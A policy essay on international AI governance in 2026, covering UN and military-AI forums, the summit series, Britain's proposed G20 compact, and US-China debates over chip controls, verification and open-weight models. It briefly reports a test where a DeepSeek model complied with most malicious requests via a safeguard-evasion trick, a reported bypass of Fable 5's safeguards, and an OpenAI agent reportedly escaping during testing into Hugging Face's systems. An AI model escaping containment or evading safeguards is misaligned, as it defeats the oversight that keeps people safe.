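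Experts will write the instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Ziegler (2026) was fairly critical of this result in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, and neither has shown any sign of wanting one. JURIST reports that Washington prefers voluntary norms and that Moscow thinks the existing laws of war are sufficient.

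Two days earlier, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. American officials apparently saw no contradiction, perhaps because an informal understanding lets each government judge its own conduct.

A second series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers more than weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a modest call to action. About as many endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defense minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits on military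 AI but fear being the only ones to respect them.

The General Assembly took up the same wider subject in December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2. The text, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, covers military AI from design to decommissioning and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", just as the later clause on the Dialogue excludes military uses. It mainly encourages governments to study the subject, write their own policies and keep talking. Such resolutions pass easily because they bind nobody, but in November 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing one on autonomous weapons that 156 countries supported in committee.

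The poor results do not show that separating military AI from other topics was a mistake. The governments that resisted rules in Geneva would have resisted them in the Global Dialogue too, and might have blocked the Dialogue itself. Campaigners who want a treaty therefore tend to look for a forum without a veto. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty must now go outside the CCW, as governments did to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those bans changed what many armies buy, but the United States, Russia and China, whose AI weapons worry other countries most, did not join either one.

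### From Bletchley to New Delhi

While the UN was narrowing its scope, the series of AI summits that began in Britain was widening. The British government limited the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the risks of frontier AI. The host of each later summit added subjects:

| Summit | Main subjects of the declaration | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI, including "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
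| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU at leaders' level, 27 and the EU at ministers' level; the United States but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access to AI, jobs, the environment, concentration of the market | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, skills, science, shared access to AI resources | 88 countries and organizations at first, including the United States, China and Britain |

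None of these declarations sets rules for military AI. In Paris, the organizers addressed the subject in a separate declaration on human control of weapons, which about two dozen governments signed.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how popular each agenda was. Britain invited fewer than 30 countries to Bletchley, and nearly all of them signed, while India invited most of the world. The American and Chinese signatures are more informative because both countries signed the narrowest and broadest texts, so the range of subjects cannot explain their absences from the two in between.

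According to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralyzing AI with regulation. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement, but the same administration signed the New Delhi statement a year later. The New Delhi text was at least as broad, but it was voluntary throughout and committed its signatories to little. Britain had a different complaint about the Paris statement. It objected that the text did not deal adequately with national security, the same omission that made such texts easier for others to sign.

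### Did the wider agenda dilute safety?

People who worry about extreme risks from AI were mostly unhappy with the Paris summit. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". Leaders spend only a day or two at a summit, so talks on energy use or language data leave less time for discussing how to test dangerous models. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish safety plans before the Paris meeting. Paris gave little attention to those plans, while a summit devoted to safety could have examined them in public and embarrassed any company that had not produced one.

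Defenders of the wider agenda reply that only a few countries build frontier models. A minister from Kenya can do almost nothing about how a company in California tests its products, but has to deal with call-center workers who lose their jobs, models that work badly in Swahili and universities that cannot afford computing time. If the summits covered only frontier risks, most governments would have little reason to come. Some of those governments may be needed later, for example because companies build data centers on their territory.

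This reply explains why governments attend, but not why their attendance would make AI safer. Adding issues creates gains when the parties trade one for another, and nobody made such a trade in New Delhi. A rich country could have offered poorer ones computing capacity in return for supporting incident reporting, but the declaration contains no such exchange. The long list of issues therefore crowded the summits' agendas without producing the gains that come from trading.

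The critics probably exaggerate how much the agenda was to blame. Vance told the Paris audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and a statement devoted to safety would have appealed to him even less than the broader one. Much of the technical work also continued outside the declarations. A scientific report on AI risks, which governments commissioned at Bletchley under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, and several countries' safety institutes formed a network. But presidents and prime ministers, who have the power to turn companies' voluntary promises into law, stopped paying attention to safety. It is hard to say whether they would have used that power if the agenda had stayed narrow.

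The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, agreed on a text in New Delhi, but by August 2026 Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described their positions at AI meetings as moving further apart.

### What falls between the forums

The same frontier AI model can serve civilian and military purposes, such as summarizing patient records in a hospital and intelligence reports in an army. The European Union (2024) states in the AI Act's preamble that a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military or national security purposes, even if they haven't modified it. The developer must still follow the Act when it sells the system for civilian use, so the army may benefit from those safeguards, but the Act puts no duties on the army's use.

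A serious error can fall outside nearly every forum, as in the case of the American military analyst whose chatbot wrongly connected a Chinese cargo ship with nuclear weapons parts. The Global Dialogue cannot take up military cases. The Geneva talks concern weapons that choose their own targets, but people would have ordered the boarding of this ship. REAIM does cover software that advises commanders, but the United States did not sign its latest declaration. The General Assembly's resolution on military AI mentions "systems that support military operations" but creates no duty to prevent or report such errors. The only remaining option is the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which would apply only if the two governments agree that it covers military accidents.

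Surveillance raises a different problem, because governments decide for themselves what counts as national security. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told SecurityWeek that the Council of Europe's convention had so many caveats that it might be difficult to enforce, and her main example was the national security exemption. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption", which slightly overstates it, since governments remain bound by human rights law. But if a government invoked the exemption, someone who thought an intelligence agency had misused facial recognition could not rely on the convention's own rules on transparency and remedies.

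The EU has a similar difficulty with policing. The AI Act covers public security, which includes fighting ordinary crime, but not national security, and Verfassungsblog doubts that officials can reliably tell the two apart. The same camera system may be used to find both pickpockets and terrorists. Verfassungsblog also says a court might narrow the exception. The UN's clause is less restrictive because it excludes only military AI. A delegate to the Global Dialogue could raise surveillance by the police or a civilian spy agency as a human rights matter, though the Dialogue has no power to act on it.

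The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many of the dangers that the Bletchley summit focused on would appear first in such systems, inside a company's laboratory.

No AI forum has a mandate to settle disputes over chips. The Global Dialogue may discuss how developing countries can build capacity in high-performance computing, which requires chips, so a delegate could complain there about American export licenses, but could do no more than that. Ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, agreed in September 2026 to look for "unnecessary market access barriers" in supply chains, but did not mention export controls.

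Older institutions do not fill this gap either. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with military uses, does not include China. It works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block new controls. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the United States maintains that the WTO may not review American national security measures. The chip dispute has therefore been left to the two governments and those of a few other countries that make chips or chipmaking machines.

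### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will have to choose a scope for AI talks again when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

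Burnham's guardrails mostly cover the same subject as the Bletchley summit, though the last also touches a little on New Delhi's. The list does not mention military uses or chips. The G20 is much smaller than the New Delhi gathering but includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so Britain would reach fewer countries there but still have the governments that matter most for frontier AI.

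The G20's recent record offers some support for keeping the Compact narrow. According to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026), members agreed on a statement about AI and innovation that September even though China accepted only part of a separate finance statement that raised concerns about trade imbalances. If ministers had put both subjects in one document, the trade dispute might have held up the AI text. But the innovation statement dealt with matters such as skills and public services and committed governments to very little, whereas independent checks on developers would be harder to accept.

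The United States is the most obvious obstacle. Stan reported that before the September meeting, a White House official said Washington would urge G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. At the meeting, G20 ministers adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over technology policy. Burnham may be able to work within these limits, because national institutes could do the checking without a new international body. He has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December.

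China may have its own doubts about the host. Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but in the same week he announced that Britain was building an AI defense partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Britain can keep military AI off the Compact's agenda, but Chinese officials will still know about the partnership when they decide how much to tell British experts about their models.

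If the whole G20 will not agree, Britain could turn to a smaller "coalition of the willing", as the Greek news site Enikos put it in summarizing a Politico report on the plan. A smaller group could make stronger commitments, but without the United States and China it would leave out most frontier developers, as the A Coruña declaration left out the largest military powers.

Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, also leaves the military question open, because he has not said whether it covers weapons. Xi used similar words in Shenzhen, so China might accept the wording. If the principle covers weapons, Britain can expect the same American and Russian objections that weakened the Geneva text in November. If it doesn't, governments could sign the Compact and still deploy weapons that choose their own targets.

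## Should chip controls be part of AI safety talks?

The chip dispute is left largely to Washington and Beijing, which have to decide whether to discuss it alongside AI safety. Analysts in both countries have argued about this since May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue. Several American specialists want to keep chips off the agenda, but they disagree about whether Washington should tighten its controls in the meantime. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Other critics, including scholars in China, think the controls will damage the talks even if nobody mentions chips.

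### An exchange without bargaining

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments share what they know and ask for nothing in return. Officials and engineers would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release, for instance with "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. They would begin with models that help people hack computers or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Any talks on export controls would be separate.

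The proposal draws on Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who favors "parallel" action, in which each government takes precautions for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear statement as an example. The two leaders negotiated when and where to announce their policy, but neither made his own restraint depend on the other's. If governments aren't bargaining over safety, they have no safety concessions to trade for access to chips.

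But parallel action works only for precautions that a government would take alone. Suppose both governments would like companies to test powerful new models for three months before release, but neither wants its own companies to fall three months behind. Comparing test methods will not solve this, because each government needs a promise from the other. Once they negotiate promises, China can ask for chips in return. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releases might come later, when the two sides trust each other more. Their case for leaving chips out therefore applies mainly to the early stages.

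Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that China now has its own reasons to join even the early stages of talks that leave out chip controls, its main grievance. Shanghai AI Lab has begun testing models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Singer wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. He doesn't argue the point at length, but a government that already fears these risks should not need to be offered chips to discuss them. However, China could fear the risks and still hold out for chips if it thought the Americans wanted the talks more.

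Some Americans also see talks as a way to learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She also mentioned understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Her argument may persuade Americans who distrust China, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers.

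The case for separation is also practical. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both the US and China, the people who know how to test models lack the authority to make policy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the government's deepest expertise in testing but cannot block a model's release. Its staff could exchange test methods with Chinese counterparts but could not offer chip licenses. The trade officials who run the current dialogue can make policy but lack the expertise to test models.

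### Keeping chips off the agenda while tightening the controls

Before the May summit, Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, recommended limiting talks to safety while tightening chip controls in a "maximum pressure" campaign. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he put the American lead in AI at eight months and thought stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He argued that China will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. If China saw the gap widening, he expected it to accept some limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI, and to keep its promises for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating.

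This separates the two topics only on the agenda. McGuire wants to use chip controls to change what China will accept on safety, so a Chinese official who read his article could reasonably conclude that Washington had linked the topics and was refusing to discuss one of them.

China's nuclear policy also counts against McGuire's prediction. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, yet Kimmel notes that it seems to be racing for parity and does not want to negotiate from behind. If a large gap made Chinese leaders want limits, they should have wanted nuclear limits long ago. McGuire could answer that China can build warheads by itself but cannot make enough AI chips. He estimated that it would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. His strategy therefore requires China's chip industry to stay weak until the two governments reach a deal, and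 nobody knows how long the industry will stay weak or how long a deal will take.

Anthropic made a similar case in *2028* (2026) on May 14, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. The paper calls for tighter controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and says that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. The company also worries that in a close race, American and Chinese developers would release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

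The test is good evidence that some Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It doesn't show that a longer American lead would make those developers more careful, and a company that has fallen further behind might take more risks to catch up. American developers would not necessarily slow down either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other even if every Chinese laboratory were two years behind.

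Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers and the controls slow them down. Fudan University analysts raised this concern about another of its policy essays, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for not calling for dialogue. The commercial interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and companies that sell chips have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

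The political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenged several of them in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he thinks tighter controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback.

The events of 2026 only weakly support the case for a lead. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting the talks. According to Domino Theory, Bessent told CNBC that he did not think the two governments would be having the same discussions if China had been so far ahead. But Mythos also alarmed American officials, so the talks may have restarted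 because both sides were worried. By McGuire's own account, Beijing had long wanted an AI dialogue.

### Offering chips for a safety pact

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023 but changed his mind. He told The Wire China that the controls had left China only about six months behind. He was more worried that a Chinese company would publish a model as capable as Mythos for anyone to download, and that criminals or terrorists would use it. He wants both governments to review models before release, much as American regulators review medicines, and to stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones. He thinks loosening the chip controls in return, if China asked for it, "would be a trade worth considering". He would not give them up unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they are in place.

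His evidence about China is modest, as he admits. During an eight-day book tour he had about 30 conversations about AI, and was surprised by how often people brought up safety unprompted. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. The conversations do show that some influential Chinese people take the risks seriously, which he says his friends in the Biden administration had told him not to expect.

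Mallaby's view that the controls do little also weakens the case for his proposed trade. If the controls barely slow China, the United States would lose little by lifting them, but China would also have little reason to make concessions in return. As in the worked example, whether a package benefits both sides depends on how much the United States loses by granting chip access, which depends in turn on which chips Washington offers and on what terms.

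The H200 licenses suggest that Washington would gain little from China by offering older chips with conditions attached. By May 2026, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 chips each, according to reports cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. The Fudan analysts blamed American conditions, including a payment to the US government and a requirement that the chips be tested in the United States, where Chinese officials feared they could be tampered with. They thought China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Washington would probably have to offer newer chips or easier terms, which would be a larger concession.

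According to Mallaby, McGuire answers that the controls will matter more as AI requires more computing power. Developers are also releasing fewer of their best models, so Chinese companies will find it harder to make up for a lack of chips by copying American models. If McGuire is right, a trade that seemed to give up little in 2026 could turn out to have given up a great deal by 2028. Washington could reduce this risk by offering rented computing power, which it can cut off, but its November rule went in the opposite direction.

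Mallaby also reports an objection from Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, that negotiators would have trouble defining what the pact forbids. A nuclear weapon is fairly easy to tell apart from a power plant, but the same AI model can have both harmless and dangerous uses.

### Can the controls damage talks that leave them out?

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticized Anthropic for not explaining how safety talks could continue under the tighter restrictions it wants. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". An engineer might be less willing to discuss a failed safety test if the other government would use the admission to justify new sanctions.

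Scholars in China make a similar argument. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommended that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, also criticized her own government for not publishing a clear agenda, which let Americans shape the talks. Fudan University's analysts went further and called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. By that standard, Chinese observers would still judge the talks by what Washington did about chips, even if chips were left off the agenda.

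Chinese officials have been less explicit. Ambassador Xie Feng said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that in September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Neither official made looser chip controls a condition. "Reciprocity" could mean only that both sides should share information, but Beijing could also use it to ask for chips later.

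Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, used the word in the narrower sense. She wanted both sides to exchange accident reports and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept rules for assessing risk "defined unilaterally by the US". The US government could satisfy her on this point without licensing any chip exports.

Supporters of the controls can reply that a promise of restraint before each meeting would soon become a freeze, because Trump and Xi met so often in 2026 that another meeting was nearly always coming up. Kimmel describes a similar worry among Americans who distrust China, that it will draw out negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. But Xiao asked for much less than a freeze, and Washington could avoid one by setting the length of the quiet period in advance, at perhaps two weeks. The Shenzhen meeting does not settle the matter, because the harm Triolo and Xiao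 expect would be in how openly engineers spoke.

### What Kimmel's survey found

The seven former American officials in Kimmel's survey had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six participants were involved in Track II talks or AI safety work. Both groups rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

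Both groups generally thought that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was feasible. The two topics that the former officials thought more likely than not to succeed were nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

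- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from nonstate actors
- nuclear risk

Governments can begin discussing all four without settling the dispute over chips, which supports leaving chips out of the first meetings. Kimmel also thinks export controls belong in the economic channels that already handle them. But the former officials' confidence about nuclear risk suggests that a topic shouldn't be excluded just because it is sensitive. Few topics are more sensitive than nuclear weapons, and the two governments had already reached an understanding on them.

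The survey is too small to support fine distinctions. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, which might be enough to change the ranking. Kimmel also found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so they may share opinions that other experts do not. Neither group was meant to represent Chinese officials, who will have an equal say in what is feasible. The participants also rated each topic by itself, so the survey could not show whether a topic with a poor chance alone might do better if Washington offered chips in return.

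### Counting chips to verify a limit

The proposals to leave chips out assume that governments can settle safety questions without discussing chips. That assumption holds when they exchange test methods. If Chinese engineers explain a better way to find out whether a model can help design a virus, American engineers can use it whether or not any Chinese company does. Singer would withhold some details, such as the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data. But neither side would be making a promise that the other had to check, and neither would need to know how many chips the other had.

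Under a limit on training, each government would want proof that the other was obeying it. Chips are one of the few parts of AI development that an inspector can count. A developer can copy software in seconds and hide a new training method, but training the largest models requires warehouses full of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Chips are also China's main weakness in AI. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute".

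A rough calculation shows how a limit would work. In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of that size would take about 32,000 H200s three months. A Chinese company that bought all 75,000 chips allowed under its license could finish the same run in less than six weeks.

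To enforce such a limit, each government could declare its large data centers, and inspectors could compare the chips there with manufacturers' sales records. The inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. One option is a meter in each chip that records how much work it does.

Export controls make this kind of verification harder in some ways. A company cannot declare smuggled chips without admitting that it broke the rules, and if the Chinese government reveals its data centers, it might help Washington decide what to restrict next. If the controls push Chinese companies toward domestic chips, American officials will have no say over whether those chips contain meters. Ding made this point briefly, warning that tighter controls would be especially damaging if governments came to rely on monitoring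 inside chips. China's fear of tampering with the H200 shows how it might react to an American meter.

The controls can also help, because fewer chips are easier to count and licensed sales leave a record of where the chips went. Washington could even allow sales on the condition that inspectors may visit the chips. Chip access and safety would then be substantively linked, as parts of the same arrangement.

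Governments can count chips without changing who may buy them, just as the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles without selling missiles to each other. Verification therefore requires them to discuss chips, but not necessarily to loosen export controls. Keeping the two issues separate is easier for some limits than for others. A ceiling on the size of any one training run would apply equally to the United States and China, and might constrain the leading country first. A freeze on each country's total stock of chips would preserve the American advantage, so China would probably refuse it unless the United States first agreed to sell it more chips.

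Chip counts are also limited as evidence. Developers keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips, so the governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling. Chinese companies have also stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power, which Anthropic attributes partly to copying American models. McGuire says any agreement reached now would be "impossible to verify". He predicts that a much larger American lead would let Washington detect violations, but does not explain what better AI would reveal that inspectors could not find.

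Some supporters of tight controls may eventually need China's help with verification. Anthropic has discussed a pause that, as Fudan University describes it, would require laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, "subject to effective verification". China would have to take part, and its cooperation would be harder to get if inspectors' reports might also be used to enforce the chip controls.

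The two governments could start work on verification before agreeing to any limit. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cites Cold War cooperation on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques as the precedent. American and Chinese engineers could test chip meters in the same way, on a few machines that neither side needed to keep secret. Once the governments began negotiating a limit, however, they would have to consider chip policy too. Gorbachev made a similar distinction in 1987, when he agreed to negotiate separately over missiles in Europe but kept strategic arms tied to space weapons.

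### Access to American models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, on June 9. Three days later, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around the safeguards. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for all users.

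The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It is less clear who could use Mythos 5. Chatham House reported that Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners, but MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that Washington still limited the model to approved American users.

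Chinese access to models like Mythos is another hard security dispute. American officials fear that China would use such a model to attack American networks. China has reason to worry that its banks and power companies will remain exposed while American ones repair their systems. Anthropic invited no Chinese institutions to join Project Glasswing, its program for using Mythos to fix software, and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo called Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda.

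The governments could share the benefits of such a model without sharing access to it. American experts could use it to find flaws in open-source software that both countries rely on, then publish the repairs for everyone. This is close to one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials gave a better than even chance. The work would still need care, because anyone who learned of a flaw before the repair was ready could exploit it. But China would get safer software without Washington having to hand over a hacking tool.

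China may soon have its own restrictions to bargain with. In AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, Triolo discussed a report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese models, though he thought its talks with developers were preliminary. If the US and China both restricted their models, they might trade access to some of them, as they traded suspensions of export controls in 2025. Such a deal would probably cover ordinary commercial models and exclude the ones best at hacking.

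Restrictions on American models can also backfire. According to Lawfare, countries worried about losing access will turn to Chinese models they can download, and Singapore has built its national model on one. That would weaken American influence over safety standards in those countries, regardless of what Washington and Beijing agreed.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and change it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, which has helped them spread abroad.

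MacCarthy and Schonander would let engineers discuss how to make open models safer, but they warn Washington not to press China to stop publishing them, because Beijing would see safety as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. The demand would also look inconsistent, because the Trump administration has encouraged American companies to release open models. Cai similarly warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and other civilian technology as threats.

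But open models are hard to leave out of talks about nonstate actors. Bessent said in May that the aim was to make sure such groups "don't get a hold of these models", and a terrorist can download an open model. If the dialogue covers terrorists but not the publication of open models, it will leave out the easiest way for terrorists to get one. The link between open models and nonstate actors is substantive, and more immediate than the link between chips and test methods.

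Open models also have benefits, including for safety. Xiao describes an incident in which an open-source Chinese model helped contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A ban on all open models would remove such tools, so any restriction would have to depend on what a particular model can do.

China might restrict its most dangerous models without any deal. Mallaby said the head of one Chinese AI company was unsure how much longer it could keep publishing its models' weights. Mallaby expects Beijing to see a Chinese version of Mythos as a threat to its own networks, which would make restricting such models a good subject for Sheehan's parallel action. He still wants an agreement because he fears China might restrict such a model at home but let companies publish it abroad. The domestic restriction would be hard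 to enforce, since people in China could obtain the published model.

If Beijing is unwilling to act alone, Mallaby's trade of chips for restraint would have one advantage over a limit on training. Washington would know at once if a Chinese company broke the agreement by publishing a model. It could license chips in small batches and stop if that happened, though by then anyone could have the model. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of trade. Even governments that wanted one would first need to agree on how to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. That requires the shared test methods that advocates of separation want to discuss now.
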